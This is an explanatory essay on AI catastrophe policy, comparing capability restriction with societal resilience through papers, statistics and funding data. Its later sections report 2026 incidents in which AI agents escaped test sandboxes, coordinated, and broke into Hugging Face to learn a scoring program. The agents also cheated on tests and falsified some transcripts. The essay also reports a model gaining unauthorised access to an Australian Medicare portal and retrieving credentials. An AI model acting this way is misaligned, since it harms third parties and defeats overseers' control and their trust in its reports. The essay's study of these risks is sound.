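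The laboratory trial limits this argument. If AI multiplies a novice's chances by only 1.4, withholding it would prevent fewer than a third of the attacks that novices with AI could carry out. If newer models multiply those chances by ten, withholding them would prevent 90%. Restrictions also hinder people who make vaccines, because they use the same knowledge that could help an attacker. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money both to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

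The case for resilience is also stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, where patching one program doesn't protect others. Cleaner indoor air and good masks reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet. Governments can adopt these defences without knowing who will attack or which AI model, if any, will help the attacker.

Vaccine research and hospital readiness would be useful even if no attack ever came. Marani and colleagues (2021), in *PNAS*, estimated from past epidemics that a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 has about a 2% chance of starting in any year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in 25 years is about 40%. Because natural pandemics are also a risk, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University wants more money for vaccine research and hospital readiness alongside DNA screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report,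 quotes her as saying that these would help whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate.

The Federation of American Scientists also supports better public health plans, but warns that resilience should not excuse risks that people could have prevented earlier. One reason is that general defences work less well against more contagious diseases. To make an outbreak shrink, defences have to block more than half of infections if each infected person would otherwise infect two others, and more than 83% if each would infect six. Masks and ventilation that could stop the first disease might only slow the second, so it would still be worth keeping AI from helping anyone design the second.

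## Which measures make society more resilient, and do they work?

Masks and ventilation reduce the harm a pathogen can do without changing what any AI model can do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such measures adaptation, meaning that they lower the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. The paper compares this with climate policy, where governments cut emissions but also build flood defences. It cites an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance.

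Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement limits on capabilities, not replace them. They observe that people who work on the risks of weaker AI systems already rely heavily on adaptation, while those who work on the most advanced systems focus on the systems themselves.

### A phishing attack, stage by stage

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the path from an AI system to its harmful effects into five stages. A developer creates a capability (development), and it becomes available to users (diffusion). Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm (use), that use causes harm (initial harm), and further damage follows (impact). Capability-modifying interventions act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the last three, through avoidance, defence and remedy.

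In the paper's main example, a criminal uses a new model to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient. The initial harm occurs when the criminal uses the emails to access an arms manufacturer's sensitive files. The impact comes later, if the criminal sells the files to a foreign government that copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, applies the same three measures to an ordinary financial scam.

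| | Theft from an arms manufacturer | Financial scam |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoidance** (fewer attempts) | Make staff names and contact details harder to find | Visibly enforce laws against fraud |
| **Defence** (fewer successes) | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, let very few people open sensitive files | Improve spam filters and public awareness |
| **Remedy** (less damage from each success) | Plant false documents among the real ones | Insure or compensate victims |

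The manufacturer's government could also give skilled staff reasons not to work for the foreign buyer, since documents are often of little use without someone who understands them.

The effects of measures at different stages multiply. Suppose AI lets criminals send ten times as many scam emails, all as convincing as before. If avoidance halves the number sent, defence halves the share that succeed and remedy halves the damage from each success, the total harm will be an eighth of what it would have been, but still 25% more than before AI.

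The boundaries between stages are partly a matter of choice. An analyst could treat a stolen password as the initial harm or as a step towards it. The framework is most useful for finding gaps. For example, a company that only trains its staff has no plan for what to do after someone clicks on a phishing link.

### Going round the cycle

Developers keep releasing new models, so society has to keep adapting. Bernardi and colleagues describe this adaptation as a three-step cycle and define resilience as the capacity to carry it out.

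The first step is to identify and assess the risks. In the phishing case, a developer could test before release whether a model writes convincing fraudulent emails, and companies could later report attacks that used it. The second step is to find possible responses and compare their cost, effectiveness and effect on legitimate activity. A company might try a new email filter in half its offices and count how many legitimate messages it blocks. The third step is to implement the best response and measure the results, which inform the next round.

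Any of these steps can stall. Society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues write that a known remedy may go unused because the people who need to act don't know about it, their institutions lack money or technical skill, or countries fail to coordinate. AI makes all this harder because it changes quickly and its part in a particular harm can be difficult to trace.

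Road safety is the blog post's main example of success. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. This suggests that adaptation can work but can be slow, because cars had been common for decades by then. Seat belts and airbags are also changes to the car itself, so part of the improvement came from measures closer to safeguards built into an AI model than to adaptation by society.

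### Layers that fail together

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence that would all have to fail before humanity went extinct. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely, and response stops it from becoming global. Resilience, which the paper defines more narrowly than most people do, stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. For example, people who live in isolated places or have several years of stored food might survive and be able to rebuild.

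For a terrorist attack with an engineered virus, for example, policing and limits on what AI models tell people would count as prevention, quarantine as response, and remote communities as resilience. So prevention includes capability-modifying interventions, avoidance and most kinds of defence, while remedy is split between response and resilience.

A disaster has to get past all three layers of defense to cause extinction. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of occurring, a 20% chance of then becoming global and a 1% chance of then killing everyone, the chance of extinction is the product, 0.02%. *Defense in depth*, an encyclopedia-style entry on an online forum, points out that halving any one of the three probabilities halves the total. This is one reason Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers. Their conclusion is about extinction,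 however. The third layer does little to prevent mass deaths, because it only comes into play once a catastrophe is already global.

In that calculation, each chance already assumes that the previous layer has failed. Multiplying the layers' ordinary failure rates is correct only if the layers fail independently. Three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together 0.1% of the time. If a common cause, such as a power cut, disables all three 5% of the time, and they otherwise fail independently at the old rate, all three will fail together about 5.1% of the time, about 50 times as often. Someone who tested the layers separately would see only that each now failed 14.5% of the time instead of 10%.

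The common cause also changes which improvements are worth making.

| Change to the three layers | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.10% |
| Halve one layer's independent failure rate | 5.05% |
| Add a fourth layer that the common cause also disables | 5.01% |
| Halve the chance of the common cause | 2.60% |
| Add a fourth layer that the common cause can't affect | 0.51% |

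Backups can all fail from a common cause. At Maersk, the NotPetya malware destroyed every copy of the network access data except one that happened to be offline. AI tools from different suppliers may also fail together, because they make some of the same errors.

### Measuring a country's resilience

Governments have seen few AI-assisted disasters, so they have little evidence of how well their defences work. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, borrow a method from disaster planning by measuring in advance the conditions that are likely to affect how a disaster turns out. They sort these indicators into three groups.

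Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely. The term is broad here, since it includes reliance on digital services (a form of exposure) and the presence of terrorist groups (a threat). Coping capacity covers what a country can use immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the risk over several years, such as training more security specialists.

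Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia, using public data on cyber, chemical and biological risks. Some of the results conflict.

| | Encouraging | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyber** | A United Nations agency puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity | Only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024 |
| **Chemical and biological** | Second in the world for disease surveillance and reporting, according to the Global Health Security Index | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6, and no requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA |

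They did not give Australia an overall score because they had no baseline. Nobody has established what share of government bodies must meet the security rules for a country to count as resilient. Some of the indicators are also weak. To estimate how many cybersecurity professionals Australia has, they counted its software developers on GitHub, most of whom presumably don't work on cybersecurity. Another indicator is the B-minus that the AI model Claude apparently gave the national plan for chemical and biological incidents.

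The trial still produced practical suggestions, including larger medical stockpiles and better compliance with security rules across government. AI developers could also use such results. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a developer might make its model refuse more requests in countries poorly prepared for cyberattacks.

Indicators that measure each system separately can easily miss the links between systems. For example, after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

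In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents. Their 16 indicators include how much an agent may do without approval, whether users can stop it quickly, and whether the company repairs the harm its agents cause. They tried the indicators on Microsoft by searching 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords and analysing 142 relevant passages.

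Microsoft's documents covered resilience best where it fitted the company's product strategy, as with security software and ways to verify an agent's identity. They were weaker on emergency shutdown, public reporting of incidents and help for people harmed. The method measures only what a company discloses, so it can't show whether Microsoft keeps its promises or has safeguards it hasn't disclosed.

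Researchers have tried both versions on real data, but nobody has shown that a good result predicts less harm. Simons and colleagues propose checking whether companies that cover more of the indicators have fewer or milder incidents. Such checks are needed because the health security index that supplied much of the Australian data poorly predicted how the United States would fare against COVID-19.

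### What the evidence covers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Some measures are fairly mature, such as plans for responding to a cyberattack, while others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. The report found little concrete evidence on how well most measures work against risks from AI.

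Ordinary cybersecurity provides better evidence, and it shows how much measures can differ in effectiveness. Staff training, one of the defences in the phishing example, performed badly in a large randomised trial. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who received training when they fell for an email did less than two percentage points better on average than those who received none.

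Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity as well as a password, seems to work much better than the training. Meyer and colleagues (2023), at Microsoft, which sells the service, estimated that it reduced the risk of someone taking over an account by about 99%. They compared existing accounts instead of assigning the protection at random, so its users may also have been more careful in other ways. But even if the true effect is much smaller, multi-factor authentication could still be far better than the training.

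Neither study tested these measures against an attacker using a 2026 AI model. Training might be even less effective against better-written emails. The second proof of identity should still work against them, but it doesn't protect an organisation from an agent that gets in through a software flaw.

AI can also strengthen defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions Google's Big Sleep, an agent that looks for unknown software flaws and reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one in 2025. The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to develop systems that find and fix flaws automatically. It announced that the finalists' systems had found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43. Even when AI fixes a flaw, users still have to install the fix.

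### What the money has bought

Spending on resilience grew during 2025 and 2026, though funders use the word for very different things.

| Funder | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million, in grants of up to £200,000 | Protecting societal systems |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Marking AI-generated media, public education and similar work |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects |
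| OpenAI and its foundation | $50 million in 2025 and another $50 million in 2026 | Community nonprofits |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion pledged, with no end date given | Health and AI resilience |

The largest figure is the hardest to interpret. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation planned to invest at least $1 billion in 2026 across life sciences, jobs, community programmes and resilience. The resilience programme itself includes model safety, protection for young users and preparation for both natural and AI-enabled biological threats. The foundation describes its aim as supporting practical technical solutions that maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks, a description so broad that it could cover almost any project.

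The community grants have clearer results, in that people received the money. According to Observer, the first round gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced the second round in October, with $50 million for 163 organisations working on community services, the arts and local journalism. The *International AI Safety Report* counted the first round as new funding for resilience. The grants may well help communities, and local journalism may build some of the trust that helped countries during COVID-19. But an arts grant does little to protect a power grid, so the totals overstate how much money goes towards preventing a catastrophe.

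OpenAI also announced, in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026), that vetted developers and US government partners could use GPT-Rosalind, its restricted model for the life sciences, to build defences against disease. According to Buntz (2026), *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, the first users included CEPI, the vaccine coalition, which was applying the model to an outbreak of a type of Ebola that has no licensed vaccine, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which was using it to help design medical treatments. The programme had only just started, so there were no results to report.

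None of these funders seems to have published an estimate of how much harm its spending has prevented. That is understandable, because the programmes are new and the prevention of rare disasters is hard to measure. The funders could still report intermediate results, such as how many hospitals can restore their records from an offline backup and how long it takes them.

The sums are also small relative to spending on AI itself. The *International AI Safety Report* compares them with Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project, which has pledges of $500 billion over four years.

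### Does resilience excuse careless developers?

If everyone else is expected to prepare for dangerous AI, developers may feel less pressure to make it safe. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that talk of resilience can make harmful technology seem inevitable and pass responsibility to the people who have to live with it. For example, they found that Microsoft's guidance on recommended uses shifted responsibility for safe deployment to customers.

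Better public defences can weaken a developer's incentive to buy a safeguard that is still worth its cost to society. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $3 million and prevent $10 million of expected harm, of which the developer would have to pay a fifth. The developer would save only $2 million, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. If better public defences then halve the harm, the safeguard would still prevent $5 million of harm, more than it costs, but the developer would save only $1 million.

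It would be better to keep the public defences, which prevent half of the harm whatever the developer does, and make developers pay for more of the damage. A developer that had to cover all of it would buy the safeguard with or without those defences. Liability law and insurance can shift costs to developers, but only up to what the company is worth, as Manheim pointed out.

Most researchers who promote resilience agree that developers should do more. Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a fourth main area of the *Singapore Consensus* in 2026 because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. They also wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

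### Who would pay, and how long would it take?

Resilience often benefits people who did not pay for it. A hospital that isolates its network also protects the hospitals connected to it, but it bears the whole cost. The *International AI Safety Report* predicts underinvestment for this reason and describes ways for governments to respond. They can offer tax credits, require good security from their suppliers, or promise to buy a defensive product if someone develops it.

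*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, argues that companies and countries have a selfish reason to pay for resilience. Their long-run success depends on the benefit they get from AI minus the losses from accidents and misuse. Suppose one country gains 10 units a year from advanced AI and loses 4 to incidents. A second country starts two years later and also gains 10, but loses only 2. Eight years after the first country starts, each will have a net gain of 48 units, and the second will be ahead from then on.

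This argument works better for countries than for companies, because a country bears most of the losses when its power grid fails, while a power company bears only some of them. The argument therefore gives governments a good reason to fund resilience, but it doesn't remove the need for public money or regulation. It also assumes that the leading country can't use its two-year head start to gain a lasting advantage.

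Some resilience measures are quick to adopt. An organisation can often turn on multi-factor authentication within days or weeks, while training enough security specialists takes years. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that developers release models in stages, to give society more time for the slower measures. They also want governments, philanthropists and companies to share the cost, but they don't propose how to divide it. Until someone proposes a split, each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

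### When a defence becomes a new weakness

Every defence is also another part that can fail. Jackson expects Perrow's normal accidents to become common as organisations put fast, unpredictable AI agents, including those that defend networks, into systems that are already complicated. A security product caused the CrowdStrike outage, which cost Australia alone more than A$1 billion.

A defence can reduce ordinary losses but make a very large one more likely. Suppose 1,000 organisations each have an independent 10% chance a year of a disabling attack. They all install the same security product, which lowers that chance to 2%, but a faulty update has a 1% chance each year of disabling every customer at once. The average number of organisations disabled falls from 100 a year to about 30, but the chance that all 1,000 are disabled together rises from practically zero to 1% a year.

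For someone worried about catastrophe, the product could be a bad bargain, even though every customer is right to buy it.

Other resilience measures make systems simpler or less dependent on each other. Offline backups, hospital generators and practice working on paper let one part of a system keep running when another fails. They may add equipment and work, but they seldom create new ways for a fault to spread.

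Organisations can also change how they use a complicated defence. If the supplier in the example had sent its faulty update to 50 customers first and waited a day, it could have noticed the fault before sending the update to the other 950. Waiting leaves those customers without the update's protection for a day longer, which usually matters little but is serious if attackers are already exploiting the flaw it fixes.

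## Does resilience help when the AI system is itself the threat?

Most resilience measures protect people from other people, including those who use AI. It is less clear how well these measures would work against an AI system that acts against its developer's intentions. Toner, whose adaptation buffer is one of the main arguments for resilience, limits that argument to misuse. Societies have long dealt with new technologies that give criminals more powerful tools, and have usually adapted. But they have no experience of machines more capable than people, and Toner is "much less sanguine" about adapting to those.

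One reason is that the diffusion lag in her formula disappears if the danger is the developer's own model, because nothing has to spread. Only the forecast lead remains. In the earlier example, the buffer would shrink from 17 months to 12. If nobody foresaw the capability, there would be no buffer.

Toner also suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation worry at least as much about an AI takeover as about terrorists, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. If she is right, the two camps are sometimes arguing about different dangers.

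### Learning from failure

Defences usually improve after something goes wrong. People notice the failure, work out the cause, fix it and check that the fix works. They can do this only if they survive the failure and keep enough control to act.

Suppose there are ten ways to lose control of an AI system, and engineers discover each one only when it happens, then fix it for good. If each failure has a 1% chance of being irreversible, the chance of getting through all ten is 90%. That falls to 35% if each failure has a 10% chance of being irreversible, and to about 1 in 1,000 if each has a 50% chance. The chance that a failure is irreversible probably rises with the system's capability, so engineers should learn as much as they can from early failures.

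A very capable system might also find weak points that human attackers miss. A burglar with time to try 10 of a building's 1,000 doors has a 1% chance of finding the only unlocked one. An intruder that can try them all will find it, so the locks on the other 999 don't keep it out. Defenders could use AI to find the unlocked door first, but only if they could trust that AI.

Checking a fix could become harder too, if models learn to recognise tests as Shevlane and colleagues warned.

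### The "state of vulnerability"

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that people have more influence over the outcome. It concentrates on a model's deployment context, affordances and permissions, because researchers don't yet understand well how a model's capabilities and inclinations contribute to loss of control. The deployment context is what an AI system is for and where it runs. Its affordances are the tools and resources it can use, and its permissions are what it may do with them. For example, a hospital could give an AI assistant access to its patient records but permit it only to read them.

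Society enters a "state of vulnerability" when AI systems have, or could acquire on their own, enough capability, resources, access and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment, where a system pursues something people did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction, so solving the alignment problem would not remove the danger.

On this account, human decisions about deployment create much of the risk. Stix and colleagues expect companies and governments to have growing economic and strategic reasons to give AI more access. They recommend granting only the permissions a task needs, considering everything a new tool would make possible, and checking whether a failure could spread to connected systems.

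The Federation of American Scientists similarly says that weak oversight of a powerful AI system, which its risk formula would count as a vulnerability, could create the threat. Someone who blames fragile systems for catastrophic AI risk could therefore count a developer's poor oversight as one of those systems.

Stix and colleagues are not optimistic, however. They think society will probably reach the state of vulnerability and would then have to hold that state in "perennial suspension", using monitoring, limits on what AI systems can do and emergency plans. They don't estimate the chance of failure, but even a small yearly chance would add up. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be about 63%.

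The definition also poses a difficulty because it includes systems that could acquire access on their own. Permissions restrain such a system only as well as the barriers that enforce them, and a more capable system may be able to get past those barriers. In several incidents in 2026, systems did get past them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Agents running on the models escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

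OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scoring program worked. Early accounts, such as one in Fortune (2026), had said the agents were looking for answers to the test. The agents could already produce answers by cheating, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the program to check how they got those answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

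The models' capabilities were essential. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, combined them and divided up the work. Weaker models would probably not have escaped the test environment, however poor the oversight.

OpenAI's oversight was also poor. It had not applied the safeguards it uses in its products, and it later found that ChatGPT's normal set-up could make the research model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It also did not monitor the agents' reasoning during these tests. An internal team had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant what the team had seen was.

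The design of the tests and the training probably contributed too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common during a training run used to produce the research model, and that the training had rewarded it.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This claim may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The outside investigators could not resolve this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their investigation.

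Hugging Face's own response worked better. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled the login credentials involved when OpenAI asked it to. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alert that led to its investigation.

### The Australian Medicare portal

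An incident a month earlier seems to have required less skill. On 19 June an internal OpenAI model was researching government spending on skin medicines in Victoria, Australia. When it had trouble finding the figures, it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands and retrieved internal files and credentials but did not reach individual patient records.

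Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the breach "not super-sophisticated". The portal had a weakness the model could exploit, and OpenAI was running the model without its full set of safeguards. But the model's capability also mattered, because a simpler search tool would have stopped when it couldn't find the answer.

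The structure of the government's systems limited the damage. Officials said the portal held only aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that handle personal claims (News, *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites*, 2026).

Detection and reporting went badly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to show that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI waited another four weeks before emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI said in the email that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but its later account contradicted this.

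Kwon agreed that the Australian agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its response as well as the access itself.

The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to set up a regulator that can penalise AI companies, and to require the companies to report misaligned behaviour. That would help victims learn about failures they can't see. But the government published only the review's 18 recommendations, not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026),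 which cites the *Guardian*. So other organisations can't learn much from what went wrong on the government's side.

### Other incidents, and how serious they were

Information Age reports that misaligned agents from Anthropic, like those from OpenAI, have hacked other organisations' websites, though Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government sites.

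The Medicare breach fits the argument of Stix and colleagues fairly well, because tighter limits on what the model could do online might have prevented it without any change to the model. The attack on Hugging Face fits less well, because OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and they got online anyway.

Stix and colleagues call an event a "deviation" if it causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. More serious events are "bounded" loss of control, which is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The 2026 incidents were probably deviations, though Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion across several of its computing clusters.

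### Which defences would still work?

Containment is the resilience measure that holds up best when the AI system is itself the threat, because it limits damage whatever the intruder's motives. The Medicare portal, for example, could not expose patient records that were not stored on it. Software barriers are less reliable against a capable AI system. After the 5 July incident, OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had exploited, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to reach the internet.

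Recovery measures such as offline backups and practice working on paper are also useful regardless of who or what caused the damage. Masks and clean indoor air would likewise be useful in an epidemic that an AI system helped to cause. But recovery from a cyberattack lasts only if someone stops the attacker. OpenAI could quarantine the research model because it controlled the model's parameters. If a model had copied itself to computers around the world, no single company could quarantine it, and hospitals might restore their systems only to lose them again.

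Incident response can still work when the AI system is the threat, if people notice the problem in time and have the authority to act. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would be fast enough with a day's warning, which OpenAI says it could have had in July. A faster AI system might leave no time for a person to decide, so OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

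Other defences depend on the adversary being weaker. Visible law enforcement can deter a fraudster, but an AI system has no reason to fear prison. Penalties can still make its developer more careful. Fixing a flaw after an attack helps only if the first attack was survivable and the next one uses the same flaw.

Investigators also need records they can trust. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that these were easily spotted tests and that the investigators did not see agents alter the original records. He also notes that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A more capable system with a reason to hide its actions could make the next investigation much harder.

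According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to determine whether training caused a model's misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, which is reasonable after an incident has been contained but too slow while one is still uncontained. Gradual disempowerment might not produce an incident to investigate.

In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a guess about future systems, and there were several warnings in 2026, including the Medicare and Anthropic cases. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack left tens of thousands of readable messages about what they were doing, and developers can't count on the next warning being so easy to read.

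## What should come first under each view?

Someone who thinks dangerous capabilities cause most of the risk would start with AI chips, model parameters and the companies that hold them, while someone who blames fragile systems would start with hospitals, water companies and vaccine factories. The published programmes are less far apart, because even the best-known plan for restricting AI treats restriction as a way to gain time for better defences. The main disagreements are about how long restrictions can last and how much freedom is worth giving up for them.

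### Restricting access

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a detailed case for nonproliferation: keeping AI that could help make weapons of mass destruction away from terrorist groups and small pariah states, much as governments restrict enriched uranium.

The first is compute security, which means knowing where advanced AI chips are. Anyone selling them would need a licence that identifies the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations. A chip could also estimate its own location from signal delays and switch itself off if someone had smuggled it across a border. Some chips might need regular cryptographic permission to keep working.

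The second part, information security, protects model parameters and research ideas from theft and leaks. Companies would vet their staff and give access only to people who need it. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but think it implausible to keep out a superpower's spies. Trying could drive away many of the foreign researchers American AI companies depend on. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest an international ban on releasing open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist.

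The third part, AI security, consists of safeguards on the models that people can use. Models would refuse dangerous requests, filters would catch some of what got through, and virologists with a legitimate need could get fuller access after an identity check. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their models to cause great harm.

The plan depends heavily on China. If China can probably get advanced models anyway, the United States has to rely on it not to publish them, and Chinese companies released some of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues expect self-interest to lead China to cooperate, as Russia did when the United States helped it secure nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. The comparison is imperfect because Russia had little to gain from losing track of uranium, while a Chinese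 company can win customers and influence by publishing a model.

### Delay with a purpose

Toner criticises Hendrycks and colleagues for trying to keep a fixed capability out of reach indefinitely. The 14 April 2025 version of their paper doesn't go that far. It calls nonproliferation "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and says this approach gives policymakers time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. But the passage is short and comes at the end of a long chapter on restrictions.

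Toner emphasises what to do with the time. In cybersecurity, she suggests a large programme to teach infrastructure companies about coming attacks and help them change their practices, along with plans for recovering from an attack that affects the whole economy. In biosecurity, her suggestions include DNA screening, broad-spectrum antivirals, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She offers these as a sketch for specialists to improve.

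She would still accept some restrictions. For example, she thinks location checks on chips might help the United States and China verify an agreement about the most advanced models, though she doubts the checks would stop terrorists.

Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want something much like her own strategy. They would delay open releases of new capabilities by a year or two, protect American models from theft and give defenders time to adapt. Even that delay would usually be a big change, since Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability, in the 2026 *Singapore Consensus*.

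### Resilience as the main approach

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) go further and tell policymakers to reject nonproliferation. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet. They say its effects may be enormous but will take decades to arrive, because organisations change slowly. They expect people to remain in control of AI throughout.

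They sort resilience measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building knowledge and skill, for example through research on AI risks, openness from developers and technical expertise in government
- defences that would help whatever AI becomes, including early warning systems, incident reporting and incentives for defenders to use AI
- spreading AI and control over it more widely, through open models, competition and several regulators instead of one.

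Narayanan and Kapoor hope people with very different views of AI can agree on the first three groups. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend pursuing it cautiously while preparing to change course. They conflict with Hendrycks and colleagues mostly over this fourth group, because nobody can both publish a dangerous model's parameters and restrict who has them.

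Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual way of settling such conflicts, estimating the chance of a catastrophe and weighing a policy's benefits against its drawbacks. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but AI catastrophes have no similar record. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind the policies were wrong. By that standard, a short delay before an open release looks fairly good too, because users would wait only a few extra months if the danger is small, and the delay could prevent great harm if the danger is large.

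The argument that existing defences against bioterrorism will also work against terrorists who use AI is hasty. AI-redesigned proteins got past DNA-screening software until its makers updated it, so some defences have to change because of AI.

### Is AI a normal technology?

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) calls their essay one of the best and wisest things he has read about AI. He writes that it fits what has happened to jobs, since American unemployment is still below 5% years after ChatGPT appeared. But he also asks what would follow if it were wrong. His main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds a better one. He notes that cars never improved themselves this way. He cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a 60% chance that recursive self-improvement will arrive by 2028. A country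 that achieved it first might gain a lasting advantage over its rivals, and dangerous capabilities could appear faster than governments can respond.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 reply quotes Thompson as saying he can understand a plan that treats AI as abnormal and lets the government stop companies from selling products it considers too dangerous. They take him to support such action, though they say he leaves the details vague. In their view, government action becomes more "extraordinary" the more it has these features:

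- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

They don't rule out such action but think it needs a stronger justification. They rank pre-release testing fairly low on this scale and accept that it could give defenders more time.

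The reply also separates two arguments that readers often merge, one about jobs and one about misuse. Slow adoption explains why AI has not caused mass unemployment, but attackers can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Calm labour markets, Thompson's main evidence that AI is normal, are therefore weak evidence about the risk from cyberattacks or pathogens. For those risks, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the balance between attack and defence and on society's ability to adapt.

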